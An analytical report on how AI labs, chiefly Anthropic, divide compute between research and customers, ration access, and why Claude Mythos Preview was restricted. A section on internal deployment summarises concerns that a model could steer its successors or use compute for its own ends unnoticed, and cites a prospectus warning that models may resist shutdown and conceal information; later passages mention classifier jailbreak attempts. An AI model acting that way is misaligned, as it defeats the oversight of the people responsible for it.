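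How a lab charges affects who gets an expensive model. Usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the other 21%, according to Sacra. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from customers who pay for what they use, so it can offer them a costly model if they think it's worth the price. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, and Thompson calls that consumer base a big opportunity cost for OpenAI until advertising brings in enough money.

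Serving consumers has an opportunity cost for Meta, because it could use the same chips to train its next model or rent them to another lab, as SpaceX does with much of its capacity. That cost may well be lower than OpenAI's, but Thompson goes too far in saying that Meta has none because it has no cloud or enterprise business to supply.

The rule is hard to apply because the value of research is hard to estimate. Customers pay this month, but an experiment may not bring in revenue until next year, if it ever does. Labs still need to do research, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old and a lab that stopped training would soon have little to sell. Two sensible executives could value the same experiments very differently, and an outsider would have almost no way to tell whether either was wrong.

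### What the labs' accounts show

Anthropic describes its practice in much the same terms as the rule, saying that it assigns chips from its shared pool to wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not disclose how it judges which uses are most productive.

Its accounts do give a rough picture of the result. Two of the lines below come from the S-1, and Tom's Hardware estimated the other two:

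| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | S-1 |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | S-1 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

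Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same totals for compute.

Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the 2026 spending, down from at most 44% a year earlier. The 27% is a ceiling because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Paying and free users together accounted for at most 34%. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, which the accounts don't separate.

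Anthropic's compute bill grew by $6.62 billion between the two years. About 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and only 21% went to serving paying customers, although revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic met the rise in demand mostly by earning far more revenue per dollar spent on serving customers.

The split gives an estimate of how much Anthropic values research. Anthropic earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If the next dollar of serving had also earned $5.50, the rule would justify the split only if a dollar of research compute was worth at least that much. The true figure is probably lower, because the customers Anthropic turned away may have been less profitable than the ones it kept, and it could not have moved every research chip to serving. Even so, Anthropic would be unlikely to have chosen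 this split if it valued research at only a little more than its cost.

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute spending about evenly between research and inference, according to reported figures. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's split for the same year at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, or 60% to 40%. It derived the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went on inference. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative".

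MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public, so their figures are more reliable. Research and development took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and 95% at Z.ai in the first half, when Z.ai's revenue was only $27 million. A lab with few customers spends little on serving them, so a high research share can reflect weak sales as easily as ambition. OpenAI's huge number of free users probably explains much of the difference between its split and Anthropic's.

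Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, more than for the whole first half. About half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term rentals. Revenue per dollar of compute fell, but Sacra points out that this ratio includes compute used for research as well as for serving customers. It therefore can't show whether customers got a larger share of compute than before.

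Anthropic could have served more customers by taking chips away from research. Instead it paid extra for short-term rentals, and it expects to use still more of them in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Paying extra makes sense only if Anthropic valued the research at more than the extra rent, or couldn't easily move the chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace these rentals with cheaper capacity from its own data centres as that capacity comes online. Anthropic should then give up less to serve each customer.

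### A shortage is partly a choice

In the amended filing, Anthropic repeats that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" with more demand than it can serve. Tom's Hardware takes this to mean that a lack of supply limited what Anthropic spent on serving customers. Anthropic's own choices also limited the supply available to customers, since at least two-thirds of its compute spending went to other uses. Moving a tenth of the spending on training, research and internal use to serving would have given paying customers about 25% more compute.

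A lab might have good reasons not to move research chips to serving customers. Some of those chips sit in large connected clusters that would be wasteful to use for serving. If the lab moved enough chips to cover the busiest hour, many would sit idle at night. Giving customers more compute now may also mean giving them a worse model months later, because less compute is left for research. Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many chips each use gets, because an hour on an older chip costs less than an hour on a new one.

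When a lab says it lacks the compute to offer a model more widely, it nearly always means that it would rather use the compute for something else. The claim may be honest, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, because unmet demand sounds like future revenue. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how much research the lab would have to postpone to serve everyone, but no frontier lab publishes that. Outages and usage limits, which customers tend to blame on bad planning, also result partly from the lab's decision to use compute elsewhere.

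### Why a lab might keep its best model busy at home

A lab can use a new model in its own work as well as sell it. If the model speeds up research, the lab has a reason to keep more chips for itself.

Suppose the invented lab has 130 units of compute, and its new model writes code for experiments and catches mistakes early, so that every unit of research compute produces 50% more. The four kinds of research are now worth 6, 4.5, 2.25 and 0.45. The other values haven't changed, so the flat-rate newcomers, at 0.4, now rank below long-shot research and lose their access. If the lab had only 100 units, even its existing customers would get less, 40 units instead of 50, because the research now worth 2.25 would come ahead of them.

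A lab can run copies of a model for its own use and for customers at the same time, but the two uses compete for chips. Another reason to delay a release is that rivals can buy access to the model and use it to speed up their own research.

Faster research can also free compute for customers. Suppose it halves the compute needed per token. Existing customers now earn the lab 4 per unit and need only 25 units, while the newcomers earn 0.8 and need 30. With 130 units, the lab can do all of its better research, serve everyone and have 15 units left for long shots. A helpful model immediately pulls chips into research, but its effect over a year or two depends on what the research finds.

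Anthropic uses its own models heavily. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, Claude produced more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This does not necessarily make research ten times faster, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and much code is routine.

A stronger sign is a new warning in Anthropic's amended filing. The company says it "may imminently meet" a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and crossing it would trigger extra safety rules. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly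 to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't necessarily a forecast. But Anthropic added it only a week after the filing's first public version, and based it on internal estimates for future models.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as showing that the core of Anthropic's business is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, research compute is worth far more to Anthropic than next quarter's revenue would suggest, and the split in its accounts looks much less strange.

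Running a finished model in-house can be cheap. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model working independently on a long task) had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. According to Sacra, they used 210 million tokens. Even at Fable 5.1's prices for outside customers, those tokens would cost between $2,100 (if all were input) and $10,500 (if all were output). Anthropic's compute bill averaged about $107 million a day in the third quarter. One search is weak evidence of how much thousands of employees use in a year, and the company has other internal projects, such as a 15-person chip-design team that works with Claude. Still, the search's low cost suggests that experiments and training may take much more of the research compute than the agents that help to plan them.

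### The worry about models that nobody outside has seen

Some safety researchers worry about internal deployment because the most capable models may do important work before anyone outside the lab can examine them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made this argument in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

The report describes two dangers. The first is that a model with its own aims could do a growing share of a lab's research, with more access to the lab's systems and fewer safeguards than a public product would have. It might then influence its successors, or use compute for its own ends, without the staff noticing. The second is that a lab whose models follow instructions could speed up its research out of public view and gain a great deal of power before a government or anyone else knew. Apollo Research recommends that labs extend their safety policies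 to internal use, decide who may use the models and for what, and share information with selected outsiders.

According to Sacra's summary, Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models may act in unintended ways, including resisting shutdown and concealing information. Such behaviour could affect Anthropic's own staff as well as its customers.

Keeping a model inside the lab helps protect against misuse by outsiders, and staff who use it for a few months may find its faults before the public does. But it doesn't help much with Apollo Research's two dangers, since both arise inside the lab.

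Another reply is that commercial pressure keeps the gap short. A lab has to sell its best models while they are still new, and at the moment it does. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is on general sale and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. But this pressure lasts only while serving customers is a better use of the chips than in-house research. If that research became worth several times what customers pay, a lab could make more money by selling less, and the gap would grow.

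Outsiders can also examine a model before its release if the lab lets them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, even if its rivals don't. He expects the company's other proposals for slowing down to wait for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators would largely address Apollo Research's concerns, provided that they see internal models early and can speak freely about them. For now the commitment is voluntary. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to let outsiders test a model before staff start using it.

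A shortage of compute can explain why a lab doesn't offer an expensive model to millions of subscribers, but it is a weak reason to deny access to a few dozen testers, who need very little compute. At list prices, even a test as large as Anthropic's enzyme search would cost no more than about $10,500.

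## What do labs do when they cannot serve everyone?

A lab that keeps most of its chips for research has to limit its customers to the remaining capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly rationed access, and their methods differ mainly in which customers they affect. A staggered launch makes people on cheaper plans wait, for instance, while a weekly cap affects few people besides the heaviest users.

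### OpenAI's shortages in early 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The company planned to add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and then open the model to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025).

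OpenAI also charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to Slashdot. Those prices were 30 and 15 times what it charged for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. At the output price, a Plus subscriber's $20 would have bought about 133,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words.

OpenAI planned to give the $20 subscribers the same model a week later, so fear of misuse can't explain the order of the launch. This is about as clear a case as there is of a chip shortage setting a release date, and the planned delay was only a week.

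A month later OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread widely online. On March 27 Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and that OpenAI would temporarily limit image generation while it made the feature more efficient. Fortune (2025) reported that free users would soon get three images a day, but that he gave no figure for anyone else. Within a week OpenAI had opened the generator to all free users. Altman also warned that new releases would be late, according to NE Herald (2025), so one popular feature was delaying other products.

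### Caps on heavy subscribers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write and test software for hours unsupervised. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for it. In mid-2025 their usage limit covered five hours at a time, and some people left Claude Code running day and night.

On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage caps for Claude subscribers. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that it expected the caps to apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers and that one user on a $200 plan had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage". If that was a single month's use, it was worth at least a hundred times the subscription price. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) explains that from August 28 subscribers had one weekly cap on all models together and another on Opus 4 alone. Anthropic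 also wanted to stop people from sharing accounts. VentureBeat reported complaints from many developers that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the habits of a few.

Anthropic would have had reason to set these caps even with chips to spare, because selling $20,000 of computing for $200 loses money.

A weekly cap limits how much a subscriber uses in total, while a five-hour cap mostly limits how much everyone uses at once. Suppose a subscriber may use 10 units every five hours and 100 units a week. If the lab doubles the five-hour limit, she can use up her weekly allowance in 25 hours instead of 50, but her total is still 100 units. The change helps subscribers with deadlines, and it requires much less extra computing power than one might expect from a doubled limit.

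### Busy hours and agents in spring 2026

Anthropic's shortage of computing power affected ordinary subscribers in March 2026. Its busy period was from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when people on the US east coast and in much of Europe are at work. From March 13 to 28, Anthropic doubled its five-hour usage limits outside those hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

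On March 26, Anthropic tightened usage limits during busy hours for free users and for subscribers to its Pro ($20 a month) and Max ($100 or $200 a month) plans. These users went through each five-hour allowance faster during those hours, but their weekly limits stayed the same.

Anthropic made no formal announcement when it tightened Claude's usage limits during peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, wrote on X that the change was "to manage growing demand for Claude", according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. He estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Pro subscribers were affected most, and only about 2% of those on the top Max plan would notice, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic also scheduled its own training around the busy hours, a person familiar with the matter told Axios.

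OpenAI saw an opportunity and said it would double its own limits. A lab with more compute can use a rival's rationing to win customers, at least until the rival gets more chips.

Claw Times blames the strain on agents, programs that keep sending requests to a model without anyone typing them. Shihipar's advice to move "token-intensive background jobs" to other hours suggests the same cause. That spring Anthropic also excluded third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw from its subscriptions, whose flat fee can cover the cost of serving a person who types a few dozen requests a day but not a program that sends them all night.

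In April some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw a $20 plan that no longer included Claude Code. Fortune (2026) took this as a test of ways to limit new access to the tool.

Anthropic later turned away another group of heavy users, rival labs that had been buying Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. Anthropic told investors in October that this practice, called distillation, made up 5% to 7% of revenue and that the company had cut it back "materially" in the third quarter. On second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, that share would be $575 million to $805 million. Willison (2026), who quotes the Financial Times report, makes a similar estimate. Anthropic surely acted mainly to stop competitors from copying its models, but the cutback also freed some computing capacity.

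### High prices and lighter models

A high price also reduces use, and it leaves customers to decide which work is worth the money. In July 2026, Fable 5 was the strongest model Anthropic sold to the general public, but it made up only 8% of what customers of the company-card provider Ramp spent on Anthropic's models. The older and cheaper Opus 4.8 made up 28%. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular. Its share of the work must have been even smaller than its share of spending, because each token cost more. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic set the price to ration Fable or just to cover the cost of running it.

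A lab can't use price to limit demand from free users, so it may give them a smaller model. In September 2026, free ChatGPT users got Luna 5.6, which Willison considered much less capable than what Anthropic was offering for free. A lab can also keep the same model but let it run for less time before it answers. Anthropic did this in Claude Code in March 2026, and it went badly.

### Did saving compute make Claude Code worse?

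For about six weeks in March and April 2026, developers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of chips and had quietly made the product worse. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) treats this as established and says that "flubbed attempts to free up computing capacity" had accidentally made Claude Code "dumber" at least three times.

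On April 23, Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude Code had got worse, attributed the decline to three causes, and denied ever degrading its models on purpose.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, lowering Claude Code's default "effort" from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7 and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

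On March 26 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it do this again at every later step, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. Anthropic took over a week to find the bug and fixed it on April 10.

The last change, on April 16, was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

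InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that complaints seemed inconsistent because the changes reached different users at different times.

All three changes were meant to make the model read or write fewer tokens, so they should have saved compute. Anthropic's stated reasons were shorter waits, less wordy answers and helping subscribers get more from their limits. The last of these is much the same as saving compute, because Anthropic uses subscriber limits to share out its chips. Second Thoughts is right about what the changes were designed to do, but has no direct evidence that a chip shortage was the reason for them.

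Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. The March 26 bug probably wasted compute. Anthropic normally stores the processed form of a conversation so that its chips needn't process it again at each step, but the bug kept making the stored copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits so fast. Anthropic also restored the higher effort setting a month before it announced the SpaceX deal, and gave its next model, Opus 4.7, an even higher default. It would have been slower to raise effort if it had been desperate to save compute.

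Some people suspected that Anthropic had swapped in a cheaper model. Anthropic says the faults were in the software around the models, and that the models and the systems that run them were unaffected. Willison (2026) accepted this explanation and added that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Outsiders still cannot verify which model Anthropic was running.

### Outages

Claude was also often unavailable. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that developers could reach the Claude API about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. The other 0.95% amounts to about 20 hours of disruption, which is poor for business software.

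Anthropic (2026) published similar figures on its status page on June 10, and Anthropic (2026) published better ones there on August 26. In hours of disruption over each 90-day period, they work out as follows:

| Service | 90 days to June 10 | 90 days to August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat site | 25 | 14 |
| Claude API | 18 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 21 | 13 |

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT and 99.94% for its API, compared with 99.4% for claude.ai, according to Notebookcheck. Each company decides what counts as an outage, so small differences mean little.

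A study by the network-testing company Ookla makes the gap look much larger. It counted days on which complaints about a service on the outage-reporting site Downdetector were more than ten times that service's median since January 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But Claude's user base was growing quickly, and a fast-growing service will exceed ten times its median more easily in later months, even if it is no less reliable.

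More chips wouldn't have prevented every outage. In *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*, a discussion opened by timpera (2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer attributed a failure on March 26 and 27 to a network fault in the company's cloud systems.

The improvement also came later than the new chips. Anthropic expected the SpaceX chips by early June, but Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 41 incidents in May, 48 in June and 54 in July, then 26 in August and 13 in September. Anthropic also launched three sets of models between June 9 and July 24, which may have caused some of the incidents. Pingoru lists only 13 incidents for the part of October it covers, but at least one was open during 28% of that period, so incidents had become less frequent but were still not short.

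### Anthropic after it found more chips

Anthropic "had to ration access" before May 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On May 6, Anthropic announced its deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and relaxed several limits. The table shows what the two labs did from then on.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, ended the busy-hour cuts there for Pro and Max, raised API limits for Opus | |
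| May 13 | Raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, temporarily | |
| June 5 to August 5 | Doubled five-hour limits in Cowork, its agent for office work | |
| July | | Cut prices fivefold |
| September 14 | Ended the 50% increase and made 25% permanent | |
| Later in September | Released Opus 5.5; gave free users Sonnet 5.5 | Released GPT-6 Sol and Luna an hour after Opus 5.5 |
| October | Gave Max and Team subscribers API credits worth up to their monthly fee | Offered nearly the same credits |
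| November | Released Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1 | |

New capacity explains most of what happened on May 6. Anthropic attributed the higher limits to its recent compute deals in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Dario Amodei said on stage that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in making the deal sound good for customers, but the compute figures are consistent with its explanation. Colossus 1 has nearly a quarter as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet in December 2025, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic gave the whole site to those customers, it could have nearly doubled their compute,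 though the increase would have been somewhat smaller if the fleet had already grown by May.

Anthropic could have used those chips for research. Competition helps explain why customers got them instead, since OpenAI had offered higher limits just as Anthropic was tightening its own.

The temporary increases are harder to interpret. Anthropic first offered the higher weekly limits as a promotion ending in mid-July (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic then extended them four times. A lab that is unsure how much demand its chips can meet might well do this, since ending a promotion annoys customers less than cutting a standard limit.

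The September change still annoyed subscribers. Anthropic presented it as a permanent 25% increase, but also admitted that it was a 17% cut from what they then had (from 150% of the original level to 125%). The software developer Reece (2026) had to read the announcement a few times before he saw that it was "actually bad news". Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from about $4.8 billion at the start of the year to nearly $17 billion, so the new chips had to meet far more demand. In the same quarter, Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute.

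That makes spare capacity an unlikely reason for the 20% price cuts on Opus in September and Fable in November. Greater efficiency and pressure from OpenAI are better explanations. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5.5 would cost customers up to 30% less than Sonnet 5 for most work, at the same price per token. In the company's November video for investors, co-founder Tom Brown said that compute multipliers give it an advantage, but his example was about training and he was selling shares, so his claim is weak evidence about the cost of serving. The pressure from OpenAI is clearer, since it cut prices in July and released new models an hour after Anthropic did. Anthropic also put pressure on OpenAI, which copied its API credits within a month.

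Heavy Claude users were still reaching their usage limits in November. One Team subscriber reported reaching the weekly limit about 30 hours after it reset, according to Kiến Thức's *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí*. Anthropic admitted that bugs had used up customers' allowances too fast and gave each paying subscriber one free reset.

Free users got little of the new capacity directly. Anthropic left them out of the higher Claude Code limits in May, the summer promotions and the November reset. The *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion* (2026), for example, excludes free plans. In September, free users did get Sonnet 5.5, a better model that was probably also cheaper for Anthropic to run.

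## Was Claude Mythos Preview held back for safety or for lack of compute?

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that nearly all its subscribers would not get its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying the model was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic was also cutting subscribers' usage limits at the time, and some outsiders suspected the real reason was that it lacked the chips to run the model for everyone.

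Anthropic probably held Claude Mythos Preview back for both reasons. Safety concerns better explain who got the model in April and why Anthropic still restricts the version without cyber safeguards, while the compute shortage better explains how Anthropic treated subscribers once a public version existed.

### From the leak to the closed release

Mythos became public by accident on March 26, 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of an Anthropic blog post. In the draft, Anthropic introduced a new tier of model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, its top tier until then. Anthropic wrote that the new model scored far higher than Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and that it was expensive to serve. Two versions of the draft later appeared online, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara, according to The Decoder's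 *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

Anthropic wrote the draft before anyone had accused the company of using safety as an excuse. The draft mentions both the model's cyber ability and its cost, so Anthropic didn't invent either reason afterwards.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free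 usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview, quoted by Stratechery, was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted defenders to repair as many as possible before attackers had a similar model.

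The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, partly confirmed this. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. *Claude Mythos #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that it could attack weakly defended systems on its own, but expected it to struggle against strong defences.

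Quartz (2026) reports that a small group gained access to the restricted model without permission on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said the breach had not spread beyond an outside supplier's systems.

### The White House and 70 more organizations

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the roughly 50 that had access, and the White House objected. Officials had security concerns, but some, including the AI adviser David Sacks, also believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. One source feared the newcomers would use so much compute that the government's use of Mythos would suffer, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Both articles draw on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

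An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, May 1, 2026). Six months later, the company told investors that it had consistently been short of compute.

The two statements can both be true, because the first was about 70 more organizations and the second was about the whole business. If the first 50 organizations had shared the $100 million in credits equally, each would have had $2 million. Seventy more like them would have used $140 million at list prices, or about 1.6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. This is a rough estimate, because some partners may have spent much more than their credits. Still, Anthropic spent billions on research compute, so it could have found the chips for 70 more organizations if it wanted to.

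On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, after what it called close collaboration with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of them as suppliers of software that others depend on, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### Fable 5 and its suspension

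On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with new safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in its launch post as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

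The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past all the safeguards. They had not found one, although AISI had made some progress.

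Anthropic also gave subscribers access to Fable 5 in stages because it expected demand to be high and "difficult to predict", a reason unrelated to hacking. Customers who paid by the token could use it freely from the first day. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that subscriptions would include Fable 5 until June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits unless Anthropic had enough capacity to keep it in their plans.

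The plan lasted three days. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials, according to PBS. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

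Anthropic complied but thought the order was unjustified. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

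The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly limits on it until July 7, after which they would need usage credits. Anthropic later changed this policy, and from July 20 it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans at half the usual limits. It gave Pro and Team Standard subscribers a one-time $100 credit instead.

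In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes the original plan to worries about compute and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder describes that model as similar in performance at a third of the cost. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to serve the extra use from subscribers.

### Four explanations for April

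Ben Thompson of Stratechery supported using Mythos to fix flaws first, but gave other reasons why Anthropic might want to limit it. It was short of compute. It could sell the model to a few companies able and willing to pay a lot, while subscribers on a flat fee would have made the shortage much worse. And a closed release made it harder for competitors to copy the model by distillation. Together with Anthropic's own reason, that makes four explanations, and each predicts something different:

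| Explanation | Who should get the model first | What should end the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Defenders of important software, even if they pay little | Safeguards that work, or vetting of each user |
| Shortage of compute | Any paying customer, up to the capacity available | More chips or a more efficient model |
| Protection against copying | Customers unlikely to train a rival model on the answers | A reliable way to detect copying |
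| Preference for pay-by-use | Anyone who pays by the token | Extra payments from subscribers |

Anthropic was short of compute. Suppose it had opened Mythos Preview to all its customers in April and a fifth of their tokens had moved to it from Opus 4.6. If compute per token rose in line with price, serving those customers would have taken 80% more compute. That was far more than Anthropic could easily have found while it was tightening limits during busy hours.

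The figure is probably too high for some work. In a test of web research, Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens, so the cost was the same, according to Mowshowitz. Estimates of the model's size don't help much either. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* repeats speculation that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, but the evidence it cites comes from xAI and Nvidia and isn't directly about Anthropic.

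A shortage of compute doesn't explain why Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid $125 per million tokens. OpenAI was also short of chips when it released GPT-4.5, but it sold the model to developers at $150 per million output tokens. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to developers too, with a higher price or tight caps if necessary, and left it out of subscriptions. It planned to sell Fable 5 in much the same way from late June.

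The same objection applies to the explanation that Anthropic preferred customers who pay by use. That preference would have led it to sell Mythos Preview to every company that paid by the token, and to give away much less than $100 million worth of it. The preference fits what happened in June much better. Customers who paid by use got Fable 5 with no end date, while subscribers were due to need usage credits for it after two weeks.

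Copying was also a serious worry. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Limiting access to a short list of known partners prevents this, which may have made Anthropic more comfortable with a closed release. But Google, which trains competing models, was one of the launch partners. And Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale after only nine weeks, relying on a classifier to catch copying. Outside the blocked subjects, a competitor can now try to learn almost as much from Fable 5 as it could from Mythos 5, so keeping Mythos 5 closed gives little extra protection.

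The choice of partners fits the cyber explanation best. Big technology companies and a bank make sense under either explanation, because they are good customers as well as important targets. The Linux Foundation, dozens of maintainers of critical software, and suppliers to water systems are less obvious choices for a lab that wants revenue. Anthropic also plausibly lacked adequate safeguards in April, since Opus 4.6, its strongest model before Mythos, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests.

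### Some awkward dates

Two of Anthropic's statements complicate the explanation that it held Claude Mythos Preview back for safety. On June 2 it wrote that a general release would need strong safeguards that it had "yet to develop". On June 9 it said that its safeguards were ready. No company could build such a system in a week, and Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months.

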